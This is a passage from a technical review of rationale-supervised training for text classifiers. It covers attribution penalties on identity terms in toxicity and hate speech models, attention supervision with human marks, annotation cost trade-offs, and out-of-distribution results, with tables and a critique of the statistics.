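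When annotation is incomplete, rewarding marked words is safer than penalising unmarked ones. If an annotator marks "dull" but overlooks "lifeless", a penalty on unmarked words trains the model to ignore good evidence. The loss used by Ghaeini and colleagues only rewards marked words, so it does not penalise "lifeless". In the movie reviews, where annotators did not have to mark everything, a penalty on unmarked words would cover 456 of an average review's 489 tokens. However, rewarding only marked words does not discourage the model from using irrelevant words such as "plot".

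Attention supervision can't increase the total weight on marked words without reducing the weight on the others, because the weights sum to 1. Input gradients have no fixed total, so a researcher can reward large gradients on marked words or penalise them on other words without doing both. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers and screen-clicking agents, not text. They penalise evidence outside a human-marked region selectively, because they think the marks may be incomplete.

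A developer who knows which words are misleading can also penalise attribution to those words alone, without assuming anything about the rest. Three studies of text classifiers did this.

### Identity terms in toxicity detection

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) starts from a classifier that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. Liu and Avci wanted the classifier to give no weight to a list of such identity terms.

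Their attribution is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂xᵢ du

The path passes through both the steep and flat parts of the curve. In the flat-curve example, the gradient at the input is zero, but integrated gradients from a baseline of x = 0 gives "plot" an attribution of 0.76, the difference between the probabilities with and without the word. In general, the attributions of all the words sum to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline.

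The explanation loss is Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², where aᵢ is word i's attribution and tᵢ is its target. Identity terms have a target of 0. Every other word's target equals its current attribution, so only identity terms contribute to this loss.

Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. They compared their method with ordinary training and with a simpler remedy that replaces every identity term with one shared token. They tested on real comments and on templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___", filled in with different identity terms, and averaged the results over five runs.

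| Test | Ordinary training | Attribution penalty | Shared token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments: false positives | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| All comments: false negatives | 3.5% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Comments with identity terms: false positives | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Comments with identity terms: false negatives | 5.7% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Templates: false positive gap | 2.77 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Templates: false negative gap | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

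The percentages are shares of all comments in each test set. Each gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate, so it can exceed 1.

On the templates, the penalty almost eliminated the differences between identity terms and lowered the model's output for "I am gay" to 0.141, close to the 0.144 for "I am straight". Those sentences differ by only one word, so comparing them directly tests whether the model relies on that word, and its output changed along with its attributions. The nearest neighbours of the vector for "gay" had been swear words. After training, the nearest was the padding token, which fills the unused space after short texts, so the classifier had apparently come to treat the word almost as a blank.

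The benefit on real comments was small, perhaps because the test comments have the same biases as the training data. Liu and Avci concede that the penalised classifier ignores an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. Training time rose from 1 minute to 30 when the integral was approximated with 50 steps, and to 6 minutes with 10 steps.

They used the same loss to reward words, with a target of 1 for a list of toxic terms. The attributions in a comment sum to at most 1, so two toxic words can't both reach the target unless other words have negative scores. Still, with 1% or 5% of the training data, the classifier trained with this loss was much more accurate than the ordinary one, and its advantage shrank as the data grew. A rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than both when data were scarcest, so the gains with little data may come mostly from giving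 the classifier the word list.

### Planted words in film reviews

Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition to avoid taking the gradient of a gradient. The method splits the values at each layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of words and a part that comes from everything else. The group's score is its part at the last layer. A forward pass computes this score, so ordinary training can adjust it. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between the score and a target, which is zero for words the model should ignore.

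They said the method often takes far less time and memory than gradient-based penalties, but in their digit test an epoch took 17.1 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and the method needed about 50% more memory. The savings appear when developers freeze the early layers and train only the last ones. The method needs its own splitting rule for each type of layer, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this could make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

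To test the method on text, Rieger and colleagues planted misleading words in the SST training snippets. In one version, they added "text" to every positive snippet and "video" to every negative one. In another, they swapped words so that one of "the" and "a" appeared only in positive snippets and the other only in negative ones, which affected 27% of the data. In the last version, they did the same with "he" and "she", which affected about 2%. They then tested an LSTM on snippets without these correlations.

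| Planted words | Error with ordinary training | Error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 43.4% | 24.6% |
| "the" and "a" | 42.2% | 31.8% |
| "he" and "she" | 35.8% | 22.0% |

The last row covers only test snippets that contain the pronouns. Since the test data break the link between the planted words and the label, the drop in error is good evidence that the LSTM relied on those words less. It's unclear how much reliance remained, because Rieger and colleagues don't give the error of the same network trained on unaltered snippets. They also knew exactly which words were misleading, and a developer with ordinary data usually doesn't.

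### Group names in hate speech classifiers

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied a penalty to BERT. They listed 25 words that often identify a group, such as "muslim", "women" and "black", from the strongest features of a simple hate speech classifier. For each listed word w in a text, they computed

φ(w) = s(text) − s(text with w masked)

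where s is the raw score for hate minus the raw score for non-hate. The explanation loss is the sum of φ(w)² over the listed words. This attribution, called occlusion, needs only extra forward passes. It also measures the effect of a real deletion, so a flat curve can't hide the word's influence.

A second version, sampling and occlusion, replaces the words around w with samples from a language model and averages φ(w) over these samples before squaring. If "black" raises the hate score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Plain occlusion penalises any effect w has in the given text, even if the effect is legitimate.

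Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 1,059 of them hateful. For Stormfront, they used only 10 of the listed words. To measure false positives, they collected *New York Times* articles containing the listed words, 12,500 for the Gab models and 5,000 for the Stormfront models. They assumed that none was hateful, so they counted every "hate" prediction as an error. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated much of the study with the original code. The table gives the percentage of news articles that each model called hateful, averaged over ten runs.

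| Training | Gab, original | Gab, repeated | Stormfront, original | Stormfront, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2 | 29.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Listed words removed | 10.2 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 16.8 | 25.4 | 6.1 | not run |
| Sampling and occlusion, λ = 1 | 9.9 | not run | 4.6 | 9.1 |

The reduction from plain occlusion on Gab was large both times. On Stormfront, the gain from sampling and occlusion did not reappear, and the original differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

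A classifier that never predicted hate would have no false positives, so these rates need a check against performance on hateful posts. In the original Gab experiment, F1 for hate speech was 67.9 with ordinary training. It fell to 64.1 with plain occlusion and 66.7 with the stronger sampled penalty, the two penalties that cut false positives most, and rose to 69.5 with the weaker sampled penalty. Removing the listed words cut false positives about as much as those two penalties, but recall, the share of hateful posts that the model found, dropped from 66.8% to 60.1%. With the stronger sampled penalty, recall was 69.4%. This fits the claim that the penalised model still used the group names in context, but it also had lower precision, so part of the difference may arise because it predicted hate more readily.

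All three penalties lowered F1 when Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront (from 42.8 to between 39.2 and 41.9), but raised it when they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab (from 53.8 to between 55.8 and 56.9). In a ranking of words by average importance, "muslim" fell 1,855 places after training. That ranking uses the guided method, so a fall was likely. The rise of words the penalty didn't cover, such as "poisoned" and "blamed", is more informative.

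Training took about 13 minutes per epoch with plain occlusion and 20 with the sampled version, compared with 5 for ordinary training.

### Training four attributions on human marks

All of these text experiments took their target words from event triggers, known answers, word lists or words planted on purpose. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, instead used words that people had marked in each post. They trained one encoder on HateXplain, with its hateful and offensive posts merged into one class, and a multilingual encoder on about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

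Their explanation loss is the KL divergence between the normalised marks and the normalised attribution, and it applies only to harmful posts. They trained separate models with four attributions: LIME, integrated gradients, last-layer attention, and gradient × input, which multiplies each word's vector by its gradient. They then measured how well each model's highest-scoring words matched the marks, and how far its confidence fell when they deleted those words. Each cell gives the English result, then the Hinglish one.

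| Guided attribution | Classification F1 | Token F1 with the marks | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 / 0.83 | not reported | not reported |
| LIME | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.19 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.39 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.30 |

Classification F1 rose by at most 0.02, and Qureshi and colleagues don't report how much it varied across repeated runs, so these gains could be noise. They conclude that training improved both plausibility and faithfulness, but they report neither score for the model trained without an explanation loss. Integrated gradients might have produced a 0.72 fall in confidence on that model too.

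The LIME result is the hardest to interpret. LIME fits a separate linear model to the classifier's outputs, and the paper doesn't explain how training adjusts the classifier through that fit. If the program treated LIME's scores as constants, the explanation loss would not have affected the classifier's parameters. The Hinglish models may also have had little supervision, because λ was tuned for the best classification score, which gave 0.05 for them and 5 for the English models.

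## Does rationale training raise accuracy, and does it save labels?

On test data from the same source as the training data, rationale training has helped most when labelled texts were scarce. It has made little difference with BERT and several thousand labelled texts. When rationale training raises accuracy, it has changed some of the model's predictions, not only what the model displays. The gain doesn't show which words caused the change, however, and Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) find that supervising attention with randomly chosen words often raises accuracy about as much. Most of the evidence is from before 2025, and much of it predates BERT.

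### Contrast examples in a linear classifier

The support vector machine (SVM) that Zaidan and colleagues trained scores a review by multiplying its vector x by a weight vector w. Let y be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Ordinary training asks that

y(w · x) ≥ 1

The added requirement compares the review with a copy v that lacks one marked passage:

y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

where μ sets the size of the required drop in confidence. Training can violate either requirement at a cost, and the contrast requirements have a separate cost setting.

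Because the classifier is linear, only the difference x − v matters, and it contains only the removed words. In "the plot is dull and lifeless", scaled to length 1, each of the six words has the value 0.41. Cutting "dull" leaves a difference of 0.41 for "dull" and 0 for every other word. With μ = 0.1, the classifier must give "dull" a weight of about −0.245 or lower. Dividing both sides by μ gives the usual SVM constraint for an extra negative review that contains only "dull", so a standard SVM program can handle it.

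Zaidan's team tested on 200 held-out reviews and averaged the results over nine overlapping training sets. With 800 training reviews, the rationale marks raised accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3%. The gain was larger with 1,600 reviews, where the marks raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% and removed about a third of the errors. Marking only 800 of the 1,600 reviews gave most of that benefit, with accuracy at 91.7%. Dropping a random share of the marks from every review had much the same effect as leaving some reviews unmarked.

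The unmarked text helped too. An ordinary SVM did worse when it trained on reviews with the marked passages removed, and worse still when it trained on the marked passages alone.

### Neural networks before BERT

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) introduced the design that Strout and colleagues later showed to human judges. It weights each sentence by its predicted probability of being a rationale. The network estimates this probability separately for the positive and negative labels and uses the larger one. It learns first to recognise marked sentences and then to classify documents.

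They used the film reviews and four sets of biomedical articles. For the articles, the task was to judge whether a clinical trial had a particular weakness, such as patients knowing which treatment they received. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Learned attention is a similar network that learns its sentence weights from the labels alone.

| Task | Documents | Learned attention | Best model without marks | With marks |
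|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 8,399 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| Concealed assignment | 11,512 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Blinding of participants | 7,997 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| Blinding of assessors | 2,706 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Film reviews | 1,800 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |

Training on the marked sentences added 2.2 to 6.3 points over learned attention, but only 1.3 to 3.3 over the best model without the marks, which was often an SVM. The gain remained even with thousands of training documents. An article had about 300 sentences and on average fewer than one marked sentence, so the label alone was little help in finding the evidence. However, the sentence weights may not explain the whole gain, because the document classifier also started from word vectors and filters that the network had learned while recognising marked sentences, which the models without marks lacked.

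Zhang and colleagues also re-implemented the contrast-example SVM. On the film reviews it beat an ordinary single-word SVM by 2.5 points, but on the biomedical articles it had no consistent advantage over an SVM that also used pairs of words.

Human marks may be a poor target for attention even when they identify the right passage. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on 200 marked reviews for each of three aspects of beer (look, aroma and palate) and three of hotels (location, cleanliness and service). They also derived an "oracle" attention from a classifier trained on a much larger labelled set, and used it as the target for a classifier trained on only the 200 reviews. On the hotel tasks, accuracy averaged 90.0% with the oracle target and 85.2% with the human marks.

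A developer with only 200 labels can't compute an oracle target, so Bao and colleagues approximated one using other tasks. They trained attention-based classifiers on plentiful beer labels and produced machine-made rationales for the same reviews. They trained a second network to predict the attention weights from the text and its rationale, using vectors adjusted to make beer and hotel reviews look alike. Given a hotel review and its human marks, this network produced an attention target for the final classifier. For the marked sentence "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", the target concentrated on "cleanest", "rooms", "clean" and "bathroom".

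| Attention target | Beer, average accuracy | Hotels, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Human marks | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| Mapped from human marks | 77.6% | 88.4% |
| Oracle | 78.0% | 90.0% |

All four classifiers started from an encoder trained on the source reviews, so that training doesn't explain the differences between them. Using the marks directly helped on four of the six tasks and hurt on the other two. The mapped target did better than direct marks on all six.

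Zhong and colleagues got larger gains from supervising attention directly. Their task was to identify the sentiment one entity in a sentence expresses towards another, or whether one has a good or bad effect on the other. Their two corpora had roughly 2,450 and 700 labelled relations for training. When the model only had to classify a known relation, supervised attention raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on the larger corpus and from 80.4% to 88.7% on the smaller. When it also had to detect whether a relation existed, F-scores rose by about 5 points on both. Training the same network to predict the marks as an extra output, without supervising attention, added only 0.6 to 4.7 points.

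About 100 rationales were enough for a gain of roughly 2.5 points, and each additional one helped less. Zhong's team also found that training on 200 examples, all with rationales, did worse than training on the full labeled set with rationales for just 50 examples in the smaller corpus or 100 in the larger.

### Pretrained models

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) proposed judging explanations by how much they help a "student" model learn to predict a "teacher's" outputs. The student receives the explanations only during training. When the teacher is a human annotator, this is ordinary rationale training. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT this way on the marked film reviews, using KL divergence to supervise the last layer's attention.

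Jayaram and Allaway (2021), in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, studied a different task, deciding whether a reader's comment supports or opposes a topic. Three crowd workers marked the important words in each of 519 training comments. Jayaram and Allaway kept these comments in every training set and varied the number of unmarked ones, so 4% to 29% of the training examples had marks. Their explanation loss was the squared error between the marks and the attention averaged over all layers and heads.

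The table sets these results beside the SVM's. Scores are accuracy for film reviews and macro F1, multiplied by 100, for stance.

| Task and model | Training texts | Without marks | With marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SVM | 800 | 86.9 | 89.3 | +2.4 |
| Film reviews, SVM | 1,600 | 88.5 | 92.2 | +3.7 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 | +6.0 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 | +4.1 |
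| Film reviews, BERT | 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 | +2.9 |
| Stance, BERT | 1,788 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 |
| Stance, BERT | 3,801 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Stance, BERT | 13,438 | 69.2 | 68.4 | −0.8 |

BERT's gain from rationale training on film reviews halved as the training set doubled. But the baseline looks weak, since BERT trained on 1,200 reviews was less accurate than the 2007 SVM trained on 800. The test sets may differ, and BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, which would cut off the end of many reviews. The gain may not carry over to a better baseline.

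Pruthi and colleagues also deleted increasing shares of the marks, and accuracy fell as the share grew (correlation −0.72). This is evidence that the marks carry useful information. But the remaining marks were still correct, so the test mostly varied how much supervision BERT received, not whether that supervision pointed to the right words.

None of the stance differences was statistically significant. On topics with only a few training examples, where the marks might have helped most, F1 was slightly lower with them at every training size. Jayaram and Allaway claim only that the model's reasoning improved without hurting classification performance. Pretraining could explain the missing gain, but so could other differences from Pruthi's study, which had more marked texts, a different loss and a different choice of attention weights.

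In 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues also reported that attention supervision helped most with small training sets, such as 100 texts, across sentiment, hate speech and stance detection. No loss function was consistently best, and gains were larger in BERT than in DeBERTa, a later encoder. Classification scores changed little or not at all in the 2025 and 2026 hate speech experiments described earlier, which used thousands of posts.

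### Why more data leaves less to gain

With enough training examples, a model can learn from labels alone much of what annotators' marks would teach it sooner about which words matter. Suppose a review containing "plot" is equally likely to be positive or negative. If "plot" occurs in 5 training reviews, there is a 37.5% chance that at least 4 of them share a label, which would make the word look informative. If it occurs in 20, the chance that at least 16 share a label is only 1.2%. Leaving "plot" unmarked therefore gives the model useful information when the training set is small, but the labels in a large set already provide it.

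In question answering, the gain can disappear as the number of training examples grows. Pruthi's team used another model as the teacher and aligned the student's attention between phrases in the question and the matching phrases in the passage. This raised F1 by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 with 4,000, but gave no gain with 16,000. With human marks on a smaller question-answering dataset, however, the gain from ordinary attention supervision grew from 2.3 points with 500 examples to 3.6 with 2,500.

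Pretraining may provide some of the same information as the marks. BERT has learned from unlabelled text that "dull" and "lifeless" appear in similar contexts, so a labelled review containing one can teach it about the other. The evidence on whether this makes the marks less useful is mixed. In a sentiment experiment with 1,000 training reviews, Pruthi and colleagues gave three student models the words that a BERT teacher attended to most, and measured how often each student agreed with the teacher.

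| Student | Agreement without explanations | With explanations | Share of disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 78.2% | 81.1% | 13% |
| BERT-base | 91.5% | 93.9% | 28% |
| BERT-large | 92.6% | 94.0% | 19% |

The pretrained students gained fewer points but removed a larger share of their disagreements. They may have gained less partly because they had few mistakes left to correct. The explanations came from a model closely related to two of the students, so human marks might produce a different pattern.

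A larger training set also can't remove a spurious correlation found throughout the source. If "plot" appears more often in negative reviews on one website, more reviews from that site will show the same pattern, and using it will improve accuracy on test reviews from there. A model that learned from human rationales to ignore "plot" might gain no accuracy on that test, or might lose some. An unchanged in-distribution score therefore doesn't rule out a real change in what the model relies on.

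### Marks or more labels?

Zaidan and colleagues timed two paid students and two of the paper's authors on 50 reviews for each task. The times are in minutes per kilobyte of text.

| Annotator | Label only | Marks only, label given | Label and marks | Label and marks ÷ label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.252 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 0.112 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 4.5 |
| Author 1 | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.288 | 1.9 |
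| Author 2 | 0.422 | 0.626 | 1.010 | 2.4 |

Labelling and marking a review together was faster than doing each separately, because an annotator has to find some evidence to choose a label anyway. Student 2's ratio is high mainly because that student labelled each review in less than half a minute. Zaidan's team considered long reviews close to a worst case, since each label needs many marks, and expected a smaller overhead on many other tasks.

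If labelling a text and marking its rationale takes c times as long as labelling it alone, then annotators can label cN texts in the time it takes to label and mark N. Marking saves time if training on labels alone would need more than cN texts to reach the same accuracy as training on N marked texts.

| Task and model | Marked texts | Accuracy | Texts needed with labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
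| Film reviews, SVM | 800 | 89.3% | more than 1,600 | more than 2 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 600 | 81.5% | just over 1,200 | just over 2 |
| Hotel location, LSTM | 200 | 84.5% | 800 | 4 |
| Hotel cleanliness, LSTM | 200 | 90.7% | 3,100 | 15.5 |
| Hotel service, LSTM | 200 | 89.9% | 1,900 | 9.5 |

For BERT on film reviews, the marks would be worthwhile at Student 1's ratio of 1.6 and close to break-even at Author 1's 1.9. At Student 2's 4.5, the money would be better spent on more labels.

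The hotel figures look much more favourable, but the mapping from marks to attention also required about 113,000 labelled beer examples and unlabelled hotel reviews. Bao and colleagues don't say whether the labels-only classifier in this comparison began from the same encoder. If it didn't, some of the apparent saving in labels comes from the beer reviews rather than the marks.

When labels take almost no effort to collect, gathering more of them is better than gathering rationales. The film, beer and hotel labels all came from reviewers' own ratings, so a developer could have collected more reviews instead. Bao's team reached 92.2% accuracy by training a classifier on 14,472 hotel location labels, compared with 84.5% from 200 reviews with marked rationales. In stance detection, increasing the labeled comments from 1,788 to 3,801 raised the ordinary model's F1 by 5 points, while adding three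 workers' rationales for 519 comments raised it by at most 0.7.

Collecting marks is more worthwhile when new texts are scarce or when annotators must search for evidence anyway. Reviewers of clinical trials, for example, already record the sentences that support their judgements, so the marks Zhang and colleagues used took little extra work.

Marking only part of the training set often saves even more annotation time. An SVM trained on 800 labelled reviews reached 89.2% accuracy with marks on 400 of them, almost the same as with marks on all 800. If marking doubles the time per review, this takes as long as labelling 1,200 reviews, yet training on 1,600 reviews with labels alone gave only 88.5%. Together with the results from Zhong and colleagues, this favours labelling as many texts as possible before marking a modest share of them.

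Software might also produce the rationales. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported that machine-made rationales helped as much as human ones. If that holds for current encoders, it would remove most of the cost of collecting rationales.

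## Does it help on data unlike the training set?

Rationale training has sometimes raised accuracy on out-of-distribution data, meaning texts from a different source than the training set. The strongest claims date from 2021 to 2023, and a later experiment with more training runs found smaller gains. These gains are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on, because it can improve on unfamiliar texts without relying more on the words annotators marked.

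### What accuracy on unfamiliar data can show

A cue specific to one dataset usually stops working in another. Suppose 70% of film reviews are easy, and any model classifies 95% of those correctly. One model classifies the hard reviews by whether they contain the word "plot". It gets 80% of them right on the website that supplied the training data, but only 50% on a different website. A second model uses the words an annotator would mark, and gets 70% of the hard reviews right on both sites.

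| Model | Training website | Different website |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "plot" on hard reviews | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| Uses the marked words | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The problem with relying on the word "plot" shows up only on the second website. If rationale training makes a model stop relying on such cues, its accuracy should fall less when they are missing.

The reverse inference, from better out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to a change in what the model relies on, is much weaker. An explanation loss changes every training step, whatever words are marked, so it may reduce overfitting or prevent an occasional bad run. Any regulariser (a technique that limits overfitting) might raise OOD accuracy in the same way. A lack of improvement is also ambiguous, because the cue the model originally relied on may also work on the new dataset, or the marked words may be poor evidence there.

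A useful control keeps the extra loss but scrambles which words it applies to. Test sets that target a known cue also help.

### Natural language inference with BERT

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei did both in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They built one attention target from the words a worker highlighted, and another from the words in the pair that also appeared in the worker's written explanation, excluding stop words such as "the". They averaged the two targets, but used only the second when a worker had highlighted words only in the hypothesis, so that the model would attend to both sentences.

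They picked their three heads by supervising each of the last layer's 12 heads in turn and ranking them by the resulting accuracy. The explanation loss was squared error with a λ of 1.

Four of the test sets come from outside SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI annotates. The two MNLI sets cover a broader range of written and spoken English. HANS contains pairs on which shortcuts fail, such as assuming entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models. SNLI-hard is the part of the SNLI test set that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong. The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 runs.

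| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Supervised attention | Difference | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 | 3.8% |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | none |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI remained significant after a correction for testing on several datasets, but the gain on HANS did not. On ANLI, both models did no better than guessing among the three labels.

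The gains in percentage points were at least twice as large on the harder and unfamiliar sets as on SNLI. But those sets also had more errors to correct, and supervision removed 3% to 4% of the errors on every set except ANLI. A slight general improvement in the model would produce the same pattern. If supervision had mainly reduced the model's reliance on cues in the hypothesis, we might expect it to remove a larger share of errors on SNLI-hard than on SNLI as a whole.

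The control is stronger evidence. Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence and trained with the same loss. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.50% on SNLI, 78.84% on SNLI-hard and about 71.4% on MNLI. So the gains depended on which words the target weighted, not just on having a second loss.

However, this control doesn't show that the annotators' particular choices mattered. A shuffled target often points to "a" or a full stop, and a simple rule that favours nouns and verbs might have worked as well as the human explanations. Nouns made up 46% of the highlighted words, and supervising three heads raised the share of attention on nouns from 28.1% to 43.5% and lowered the share on punctuation from 14.2% to 7.7%. Randomly chosen words have also done much better as targets in later experiments on other tasks.

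In the layer below the supervised heads, the share of attention on the premise rose from 31.1% to 54.8%, although the loss did not apply to that layer directly. This fits the idea that the model made more use of the premise and depended less on the hypothesis alone. Testing that idea would require altering the premise and checking whether predictions became more sensitive to it, but the study did not include this test.

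They also tried the attention loss from Pruthi's team, which gave almost the same gain on MNLI (0.87 points) but only about half the gain on SNLI. A third method, LIREx, generates written explanations and uses them to classify. It raised SNLI accuracy by 1.02 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.85, so human explanations can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data even when they improve it on familiar data.

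There is much less evidence for DeBERTa, and Stacey and colleagues give no out-of-distribution results for it. Supervision raised its SNLI accuracy from 92.59% to 92.69%, a small but statistically significant gain. They point out that DeBERTa had less room to improve, but supervision also removed a smaller share of its errors, 1.3% compared with 3.9%.

### Eighteen designs on unfamiliar data

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi and colleagues compared many versions of explanation regularisation using three kinds of OOD test:

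- Unseen datasets contain the same task from a different source.
- Contrast sets contain real texts with small edits, such as changing "big dog" to "small dog". The main score is consistency, the share of texts for which the model classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly.
- Functional tests use artificial texts to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or ignoring a typo. The score is the failure rate.

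They combined three attributions with six losses, which gave 18 designs. The attributions were last-layer attention, input × gradient, and UNIREX, a trained network that predicts a score for each word. The losses were mean squared error, mean absolute error, Huber loss (a hybrid of those two), binary cross-entropy, KL divergence and the order loss. All the models used BigBird, an encoder that accepts long texts, and each result is an average of three runs.

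For sentiment, they trained on SST snippets and tested on Amazon, Yelp and the long film reviews. For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 × 100 for inference, for ordinary training and five of the designs.

| Design | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
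| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| UNIREX, binary cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

On SST, all 18 designs scored within a point of ordinary training, but on the long film reviews they ranged from 15 points below it to 7 above. The best design for MNLI, input × gradient with the order loss, was worse than ordinary training on all three unseen sentiment datasets, so no single design worked on every dataset.

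Joshi and colleagues write that "a considerable number" of designs gave significant OOD gains, and name input × gradient with mean absolute error as an example. They used a one-sided Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. Their published averages and standard deviations give a smaller count. The largest sentiment gain was 6.84 points, on the film reviews, for attention with KL divergence. Its standard error is

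√((6.79² + 0.76²) / 3) = 3.94

which makes t equal to 1.73. With so few runs, t would have to exceed about 2.9. By this calculation, none of the 18 designs gave a significant gain on any of the three unseen sentiment datasets. On MNLI, at most four did, all with input × gradient: squared error, Huber loss, binary cross-entropy and the order loss. Chance alone would produce about one success in 18 tests at the 5% level. It is unclear why the paper's own account is more favourable.

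The MNLI gains also started from a weak baseline. Ordinary training gave a macro F1 of 46.2 on MNLI, while ordinary BERT in the experiments above got about 72% of the answers right. Even the best of the 18 designs was far below that level. The explanation loss may have partly made up for poor training, and such a gain might vanish if the model were trained better. The decision to stop training was also based on the combined classification and explanation loss, so models with different explanation losses may have trained for different lengths of time.

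### Small edits and artificial texts

Contrast sets come closer to testing reliance, because each edit changes only a few words but also changes the correct label. On IMDb film reviews, training with input × gradient and mean absolute error raised accuracy from 88.4% to 91.1% on the originals and from 85.1% to 89.8% on the edited versions. Consistency rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. We would expect a larger gain on the edited reviews if the model relied more on the words that decide the label, but these results come from only three runs.

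The inference results suggest the opposite. The four designs with the clearest MNLI gains had 16.2% to 16.9% consistency, compared with 16.8% for ordinary training. They classified more of the edited pairs correctly, but were no better at getting both versions of a pair right. The highest consistency of any design was 19.3%.

Functional tests gave mixed results even within one design. These are failure rates in per cent for input × gradient with mean absolute error.

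| Test | Ordinary training | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: change from negative to positive | 59.7 | 37.5 |
| Sentiment: change from positive to negative, with distractors | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Inference: one typo | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Inference: negated hypothesis | 50.9 | 9.8 |
| Inference: antonym in the hypothesis | 71.7 | 84.6 |
| Inference: different entity in the hypothesis | 77.2 | 79.9 |

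The improvement on negated hypotheses is large but uncertain, because the standard deviation for ordinary training was 32 points. The model trained on rationales failed the antonym test more often than the ordinarily trained model, even though an annotator would probably mark an antonym as decisive.

Joshi and colleagues rescaled the failure rates before averaging the four categories of test, and found that input × gradient lowered the average failure rate with every loss. Attention gave mixed results and UNIREX raised it. The rescaling lets small differences strongly affect the average. On the sentiment tests that swap names, places and numbers, the input × gradient models failed 1.5% to 1.9% of the time on average, but this category has the same weight as logic, where they failed 26% to 35% of the time.

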